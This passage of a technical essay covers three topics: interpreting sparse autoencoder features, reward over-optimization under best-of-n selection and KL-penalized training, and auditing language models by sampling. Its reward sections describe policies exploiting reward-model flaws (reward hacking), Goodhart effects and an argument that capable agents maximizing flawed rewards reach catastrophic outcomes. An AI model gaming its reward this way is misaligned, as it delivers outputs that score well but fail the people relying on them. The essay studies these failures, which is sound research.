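Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the nonnegative strength of one feature. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any given token. There can be many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

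One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98% when the activation is above 5 but only 25% when the feature is barely active. Someone who looked only at the top examples would correctly identify Arabic script but would not learn that most of the weakest activations come from something else. Even so, 25% is almost 200 times the overall frequency of Arabic, so a weak activation still makes Arabic much more likely.

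Top examples also cannot show where a feature fails to activate. For example, the Arabic feature did not activate on the common prefix "al-" in several passages, where another feature activated instead.

### Explanations from the whole range of activations

Autoencoders can have millions of features, so researchers now ask language models to explain them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which passages to show the model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B short passages that activated a feature and asked it to explain the feature. Another run of the model then used the explanation to predict activations in new passages. Half of these passages activated the feature, with equal numbers from each tenth of its activation range, and half did not.

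The table gives median scores for more than 500 features. Guessing would score about 0.5. Detection tests whether the explanation identifies the right passages, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right words within them. Embedding uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the explanation.

| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
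| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spread evenly over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Explanations based on top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more passages that did, especially weakly activating ones. For one feature, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. The broader explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

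Broader samples can also obscure a pattern. The top examples for another feature were clearly about food, and an explanation based on them scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague explanation about prepositions and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54.

The average differences are small, and the embedding score favors top examples. But the comparison reveals a flaw in testing explanations only on strong activations. As Paulo and colleagues point out, such a test would not detect that an explanation based on top examples misses weaker ones.

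Newer methods often mix the two kinds of example. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, consider top examples sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are noisy, but sample the whole range for sparse features. They divide the range into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, weighting each example by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of examples in its bin. A bin with 10,000 times as many examples as another gets only about 2.5 times the total weight, so the very common weak activations don't crowd out the strong ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range.

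The choice of range is only one source of error. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanation scores change when other parts of the procedure vary, using about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The table gives the reliability of two scores, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores, and a value near or below 0 means the scores are mostly noise. Simulation tests how well an explanation predicts activation strength at each token. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

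| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Changing the examples mattered far more than rewording the explanation, and more than changing the autoencoder's design, although researchers often use these scores to compare designs. Average scores hardly changed, but on most measures the ten best-scoring features from two draws of examples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A list of a model's most interpretable features can therefore be largely due to luck, as with any selection by a noisy score.

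These results extend the lesson from BERT. We should expect some disagreement between text collections, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two general collections of web text. Testing on several datasets is not enough if each test uses only one random draw.

### Adding images with low activation

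The inputs that most activate a feature often share several properties, only one of which causes the activation. In photographs of birds, two features may both respond to speckled feathers, one to the presence of speckles and the other to how dense they are. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tests what kind of evidence distinguishes such features. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar images activated the feature more. Some of the evidence was edited images, which they made by raising or lowering the feature and converting the result back into a picture.

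The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features of DINOv3, an image model. Guessing would score 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description written from top images | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 |

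Low-activation images helped on both datasets, especially on the bird photographs, where the images are more alike. They let a judge rule out properties that are present even when the feature is inactive. Edited images helped on the bird photographs but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. With top images alone, accuracy was far below the 92% that people achieved in 2020. The judges and networks were different, and so was the task, because Gu and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that looked similar.

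Top images are still the standard evidence. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the usual language-model procedure to images. They wrote each explanation from five of a feature's top ten images and tested it on the other five plus five random ones. Most random images don't activate a sparse feature, so this test contains few examples from the middle of the range. They also found that common measures of a feature's interpretability don't correlate with one another or with the paper's own score, so a good result on one measure can't make up for the shortage of mid-range examples.

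### Text written to activate a feature

Language models can now write text that strongly activates a chosen feature and still reads naturally. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to do this. They gave the copy a direction in the original model's activations and rewarded it when its text produced activations close to that direction. An independent model assigned the text a slightly higher probability than the real passages whose activations it was meant to reproduce.

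The best of eight generated texts activated 89% of the sparse features tested. For about 30%, it produced a stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. But descriptions written from the generated texts matched only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from real passages. They were also less likely to match passages that did not activate it, so they were accurate but too narrow.

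This result separates the two effects described at the start of this section. The generated text was fluent, so unnatural input is not the obvious explanation for the narrow descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since their training rewards only the closest match. Selecting a more varied set of generated texts did not close the gap, perhaps because the model never generated text about some of the things that activate the feature.

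*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write explanations of features. Another model writes several texts based on each explanation, and the explanation's training score is the highest activation that any of them produces. For one feature related to the Dart programming language, a generated sentence reached 135.5, while the highest recorded activation was 80.6. The sentence contains several Dart terms close together, which is less common in ordinary text. So the top example in a dataset may be far from the true maximum.

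In principle, this score could reward an explanation that covers only one of the things a feature responds to, but this doesn't seem to have done much harm. On a separate test of how well explanations identify activating inputs, the trained model's explanations beat GPT-5's in five of six comparisons and did slightly worse in the sixth.

### The case for strong activations

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations deserve the most attention because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is approximately proportional to its activation. They expect something similar in deeper models but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for it.

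How well this defense holds depends on how often each activation strength occurs. If a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens and 1 on 10,000 tokens, the weak activations have ten times the total effect of the strong ones. Bricken and colleagues found that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, so the strong examples give the right picture. But this supports looking at the whole upper part of the range, which can contain thousands of tokens for a common feature. A list of ten examples could still miss much of what is there.

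Strong activations can also carry the clearest signal, as they did for the food feature. The best evidence for this comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its output toward a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 334 of these from texts about known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time when given eight generated texts, 93.7% when given one, and 61.4% when given the top eight passages from the 10-million-token collection.

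Descriptions based on the same kind of text missed 62% of the passages that activate a sparse feature. A strong, clear example is enough for choosing a concept from a list, but predicting activations requires knowing everything the feature responds to.

For some features, even a full account of the inputs that activate them would not show what they do. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple theme. They identified its role by raising its activation and observing what the model wrote.

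## Whether the argument carries over to outputs that maximize reward

Developers use a reward model's predictions of human ratings to improve a language model's output. "The output that maximizes reward" can mean the text with the highest reward among all possible texts, the highest-scoring of n samples, or a sample from a model trained to earn high rewards. Only the first is a true maximizer, and nobody can be sure of finding it.

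These outputs can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that the original model outputs 100 fair coin flips and the reward is the number of heads.

| Output | Number of heads | KL divergence from the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-reward sequence | 100 | 69.3 nats |
| The best of 1,000 samples | About 66 | At most 5.9 nats |
| A draw after training with a KL penalty, β = 0.455 | 90, give or take 3 | 36.8 nats |

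The reward here measures exactly what we want, so errors in it cause none of these differences. The training in the last row turns the fair coin into the 90% coin. The all-heads sequence still has the highest reward, but the trained coin almost never produces it.

### Training with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the distribution with the highest average reward produces only the highest-reward text, because giving any probability to a worse text lowers the average. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may only care about the best one, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

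With a penalty, training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q, p),

where p is the original model, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the formula given earlier for post-trained models,

p₊(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β [log p₊(y) − log p(y) + log Z]. If we put that into the objective, the terms in log p cancel and leave

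β log Z − β × KL(q, p₊).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at q = p₊. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For the coin, a β of 0.455 makes e^(1/β) equal to 9, so each extra head multiplies a sequence's probability by 9. The odds of heads on each flip rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and a typical draw from the new distribution has about 90 heads. If the penalty is weak enough, though, nearly every draw is the maximizer. At a β of 0.1, the trained coin lands all heads in 99.5% of runs.

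### The best of n samples

Best-of-n leaves the model alone and selects among its samples. To find its KL divergence from the original model, rank all possible outputs by reward, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, it has a density of n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the result is

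log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats, whatever the reward is.

The calculation treats outputs as a continuum, so it works only if no single output has much probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the mode. For n = 1,000, the formula is sure to be accurate if the mode's probability is far below one in a million, or equivalently if the min-entropy is well above 20 bits. Short answers often fail this condition. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws.

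Best-of-n can make a kind of output at most n times as likely, because the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is at most n times its chance in one. If the model produces some kind of text once in 10 million samples, the best of 1,000 will be of that kind at most once in 10,000 tries, even if the reward model scores it highest. More common defects can be selected much more often. Eikema and Aziz's samples suggest that a translation model leaves between 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 3,000 translations blank. A reward model that mistakenly gave blanks the top score would then select one from 1,000 samples between 7% and 28% of the time.

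The best of 1,000 samples can have an exceptional reward and be ordinary in other ways, much like the real sentences that most activate a neuron. But it will tend to be unusual in properties that raise the reward. If one sample in ten is very long and the reward model gives long texts higher scores, the best sample will nearly always be long.

Best-of-n and KL-penalized training differ mainly in how far they usually move outputs from the original distribution. At the same divergence of 5.9 nats, the ideal KL-penalized coin averages 67 heads in 100 flips, against 66 for the best of 1,000 sequences. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer match when the number of samples is drawn at random, as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's divergence is within 0.007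 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. But best-of-n would need about 65 quadrillion samples from a fair coin to get even one sequence with at least 90 heads.

### Selecting on a noisy reward

Real reward models make errors, and picking the highest score favors outputs the model scores too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

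Suppose an output's reward is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The reward has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest reward among 1,000 outputs averages about 3.24 × 1.414 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in reward, so on average half of that 4.6 is error. The selected output's quality therefore averages about 2.3, which is still very good, but selecting on quality itself would give 3.24.

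With errors like these, drawing more samples always improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three outputs. A good answer and a mediocre one each have a probability of 49% and true scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third output has a probability of 2% and a true score of 0.4, but it exploits a flaw in the reward model and so gets the highest reward. The good answer gets the second highest. The example concerns KL-penalized training, but the effect of best-of-n is easy to calculate:

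| Number of samples | Chance of selecting the flawed output | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing the highest-reward output from a few samples usually yields the good answer rather than the mediocre one, but a hundred samples will nearly always include the flawed output, which then scores highest.

### Heavy-tailed errors

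Quality can also fall when the error is independent of quality, if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

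If the error is heavy-tailed and the quality is not, an extremely high reward almost always comes from a huge error. For example, let quality be standard normal and let the error follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal. Among a million samples, the highest reward is usually above 100, while the highest quality is only about 5. The quality of the highest-reward output averages about 0.03, hardly better than a random sample. If the error were also standard normal, that average would be about 3.4.

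A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. They raise the total probability of all outputs with a reward above some threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however high the threshold is, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If rewards follow the same Student's t distribution, c is 10 and the threshold is a million, the average reward rises by about 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Average quality need not improve at all, since 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs still come from the ordinary range of rewards. If the rewards were standard normal, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02.

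These theorems show that such models exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit.

The independence matters. Suppose that errors are normal with a variance of 4 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. The highest rewards then go to mediocre outputs with large errors, and average quality levels off at 1 however high a reward one demands. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among outputs with an extreme reward, those with a quality near 1 need the smallest error and so dominate.)

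To test whether rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, they had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

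### Early measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization means that pushing a reward higher makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments. They then optimized a language model's outputs against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

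The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score well:

- For best-of-n, d (α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, d (α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so developers could optimize against them further before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

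Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to selection on noise. That can't explain why gold scores decline, which they attribute mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors probably depend on quality, though they can't exclude heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

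Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% as M goes from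 600 to 300,000.

Their theory explains why growth is so slow. It treats the qualities of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. For a divergence of K nats, the average improvement in quality can't exceed σ√(2K). It also can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. The theory ignores a reward model's ability to generalize to new responses, yet the formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well.

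Over-optimization also occurs when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared a reward model with a measure of typicality. For this measure, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for Llama's ordinary answers to grade-school math problems. A large prediction error marks an answer as atypical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

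| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Typicality alone, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With 512 samples, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward beat choosing the answer with the highest reward on all three tests. On two of them, it also beat combining typicality with reward. The most typical of 512 answers is an extreme choice too, but this method's accuracy never fell more than 1.7 points below its peak. The low scores on MATH-500 are a reason for some caution. Llama-3.2-3B got about 46% on that test in the experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, so something in this setup, perhaps the prompts or the grading, lowered the model's scores.

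Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would let a developer safely stop at the first peak. As stated, the theorem can't hold for every reward model. Suppose that only outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of reward, and between the 99.5th and 99.9th, are good. The share of selected outputs that are good is then 40% at n = 3, about 9% at n = 20 and 54% at n = 400, and it falls again at larger n. The conclusion is safer when quality rises and falls only once as reward increases.

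The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for another training method, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. No single divergence is safe for all models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that when a bonus for entropy replaced the KL penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimized at divergences that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had reached without immediate collapse.

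### What high dimension adds

The calculations about noisy rewards don't depend on the length or complexity of the outputs. Three outputs were enough to make quality rise and then fall. In the coin example, the reward is perfect, but the difference between the all-heads sequence and the trained coin's draws does depend on the number of flips. With a single flip, the trained coin would produce the highest-reward outcome 90% of the time.

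The two problems can make each other worse. In the earlier Gaussian example, a constructed input could activate the neuron far more strongly than any of ten million random draws. If the activation were a reward, a program free to construct outputs could produce some far outside the reward model's training data. High dimension makes this possible, and whether the result is bad depends on the reward model's errors on those outputs.

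*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument about agents that choose actions for their outcomes. It assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are bad, that the values of different outcomes are independent, and that any particular outcome is rarely attainable. An agent that acts at random is fairly safe because it achieves little, as when a robot with an untrained controller falls over. A highly capable agent that maximizes a flawed reward can reach outcomes that random behavior would never reach, and most of those are bad.

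To prevent this, the reward must contain enough information about what people want. In the simplest version of the model, if a fraction s of outcomes is safe, each is attainable with probability a, and the agent must reach a safe one with probability v, the reward needs at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information. If s and a are both one in a million and v is one half, this comes to about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is not much. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, because describing one outcome of a complex task might take terabytes. The independence assumption is also strong, since people can usually judge a new outcome by its similarity to familiar ones. The researchers extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but the values of different groups must still be independent.

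They also prove that some flawed rewards are useful if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to its original behavior.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimization, summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. For a language model, one could draw 1,000 samples and pick at random among the ten with the highest rewards, which approximates a q of 0.01.

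A quantilizer chooses only among the top actions, which have a total probability of q under the base distribution. This multiplies the probability of each by 1/q and rules out the rest. The expected amount of any harm, including harms that the utility function leaves out, therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/q. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. Among all methods that stay within this limit for every possible harm, quantilization has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

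Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely. For standard normal rewards, the average reward is 3.37 for a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

A quantilizer's caution can mean lower quality than picking the highest-reward sample. In the earlier example with equal amounts of quality and error, a q of 0.01 gives an average quality of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. Half the reward is still error, because a quantilizer limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. It also rarely selects excellent actions that the base distribution almost never produces.

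The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so if people often make a certain mistake, a quantilizer may make it up to 1/q times as often. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that the method suits cases where the reward may omit some possible failures but accounts for the mistakes its designers often make. The guarantee is the best available when whatever the reward omits can only make an action worse. That assumption fails if an action has large hidden benefits.

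MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason to expect trouble over many steps is that the increases in probability multiply. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing once among whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent would then need a base distribution over whole plans.

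## What auditing a single best output reveals and what it misses

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, so someone has to measure how often that distribution produces harmful outputs. Language model auditors have the same task, and many do it by reading one greedily decoded answer per prompt.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40%. Greedy decoding gives A on every run, as it would for a model that answers A 99% of the time, so an auditor who uses only greedy decoding can't tell the two models apart. From 100 plain samples, the auditor would estimate A's share as about 60%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Greedy decoding finds the more common answer here, but it may not when answers are longer, because the common answer's probability can be split among many wordings.

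### How many samples an audit needs

If a harmful behavior occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − r)^n, which is 95% for a rate of 1% and 300 samples. Greedy decoding will probably never show the behavior, and repeating it 300 times doesn't help, because every run gives the same text. But occasionally a harmful string with a probability of only 1% is the mode, like the blank abstract in the second view, and an auditor who saw only the mode would think the model always misbehaves.

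An audit that finds no instance of a behavior can show only that the behavior is rare. If its true rate is r, the chance that none of n samples shows it is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. So 300 clean samples are good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 that it is below about 0.1%. Much lower rates can still matter when many people use a model.

| Rate of the behavior | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 300 samples | Expected cases in 10 million uses |
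|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.03% | 10 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Even if a thousand sampled outputs were all harmless, a billion uses could still produce 3 million harmful ones.

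The 3/n rule assumes the auditor recognizes every case. If the auditor misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes the samples come from the prompts and settings that people will use.

To estimate the overall rate of a behavior, it is better to sample many prompts once each than a few prompts many times. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the behavior and the rest never do. One sample from each of 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly reveal it, but 100 samples from each of 10 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Taking many samples per prompt is useful for estimating how likely a particular prompt is to trigger the behavior.

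### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular information, such as personal data or copyrighted text, while keeping its other abilities. Even a small chance of revealing the information can matter here. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that greedy decoding is the wrong test and proposed sampling n answers to each question. They score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (a full leak) and compute four limits, each of which holds with a chosen confidence:

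- The binary bound limits the probability that an answer leaks at all. It is the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on a rate, and an exact version of the 3/n rule that also works when some samples leak.
- The general bound limits the probability that an answer leaks more than a chosen share of the information. It is the observed share of such answers plus √(log(1/α)/(2n)), where α is the accepted risk of error.
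- The expectation bound limits the average leak.
- The standard deviation bound limits how widely the leaks vary.

With 1,024 samples and an α of 1%, the binary bound for a clean audit is 0.45%. The general bound adds 4.7 percentage points regardless of the results, so it cannot certify a rate below 4.7%. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 23,000 samples.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the binary upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. With 1,024 samples per question, a bound that high requires about 80 or more leaking answers, so the bound's caution alone does not explain the result. The researchers used nucleus sampling,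 keeping 90% of the probability, so sampling from the full distribution could give different leak rates.

For two other unlearning methods, tested on questions about invented authors, the greedy score matched the average over samples, but individual answers varied widely in how much they leaked. Scholten and colleagues therefore suggest adding twice the standard deviation to the average for quick checks during development. They also found that three models with at most about 7 billion parameters gave more toxic outputs when sampled than under greedy decoding.

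Following the logic of the third view, they trained the model to have low entropy on the questions it should forget. In their experiments, this made leaks rarer and barely reduced the model's other abilities. The method worked less well in a later test.

### Leakage as the number of answers grows

That test comes from Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, who measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If an answer either leaks or does not, this is the chance that at least one of the k leaks. They draw n answers, more than k, and average over every possible choice of k of them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

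1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimate is 1% for one answer and 54% for 64.

The table shows their results for a model with 1 billion parameters that had to forget 20 of 200 invented authors. All answers are plain samples, and each figure is the average percentage of questions with at least one leak. The rows below the retrained model show results for unlearning methods.

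| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| NPO with the low-entropy training | 24.6 | 58.9 | 76.4 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The method leaked slightly more with low-entropy training, the remedy from Scholten and colleagues, than without it. This test used a different model and different scoring from theirs, so it doesn't show that their results were wrong.

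The retrained model is the most informative row. It was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Those correct answers must be lucky guesses or grading errors. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a similar example from a set of news questions, about which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. A model that had not been trained on the article produced the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

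Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less at every number of answers than the retrained model, which never learned the facts. These totals therefore give no sign that either remembers more than the retrained model. But a model could have the same total as the retrained model and still remember facts that nobody would guess, so ruling this out would require comparing the models question by question.

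Leak rates also varied greatly between questions. If every question had a 4.9% chance of a leak per answer, as LoUK's average suggests, 128 answers would reveal a leak for nearly every question. Leaks were found for only 60% of questions, so many must have had a rate close to zero while others leaked often.

RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers from the model, finds those that leak and trains the model against them. Its score is impressive, but the training can use the same kind of leak detector as the test, so the score may overstate how well RULE works against leaks the detector misses. The trained model also answers correctly far less often than a model that never saw the data, so RULE does more than remove what the model learned from that data.

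Leakage depended heavily on the sampling settings. When nucleus sampling kept only the top 20% of the probability, leakage on the invented authors barely grew with more answers. Greedy results would be a much better guide to a service with such settings than to one that uses plain sampling.

### Memorized text

Researchers test for memorization in a similar way. They give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the continuation exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this as the standard metric in reports on new models.

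Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If a model has probability q of producing the exact continuation, the audit formula gives the number of samples needed for a chance of at least p of seeing it:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In one example, the probability q that a single sample reproduces the passage was 16.2%, but greedy decoding did not reproduce it. The correct token was the model's first choice at 49 of the 50 positions and its second choice at the other. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that position, and its output never returned to the passage. With 13 samples, the chance that at least one reproduces the passage is about 90%.

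The auditor can compute q without sampling by running the model once over the known passage and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works equally well whether q is one in two or one in a billion, because the target is a single known string. A harmful behavior can take countless forms, so an auditor usually has to sample outputs and grade them.

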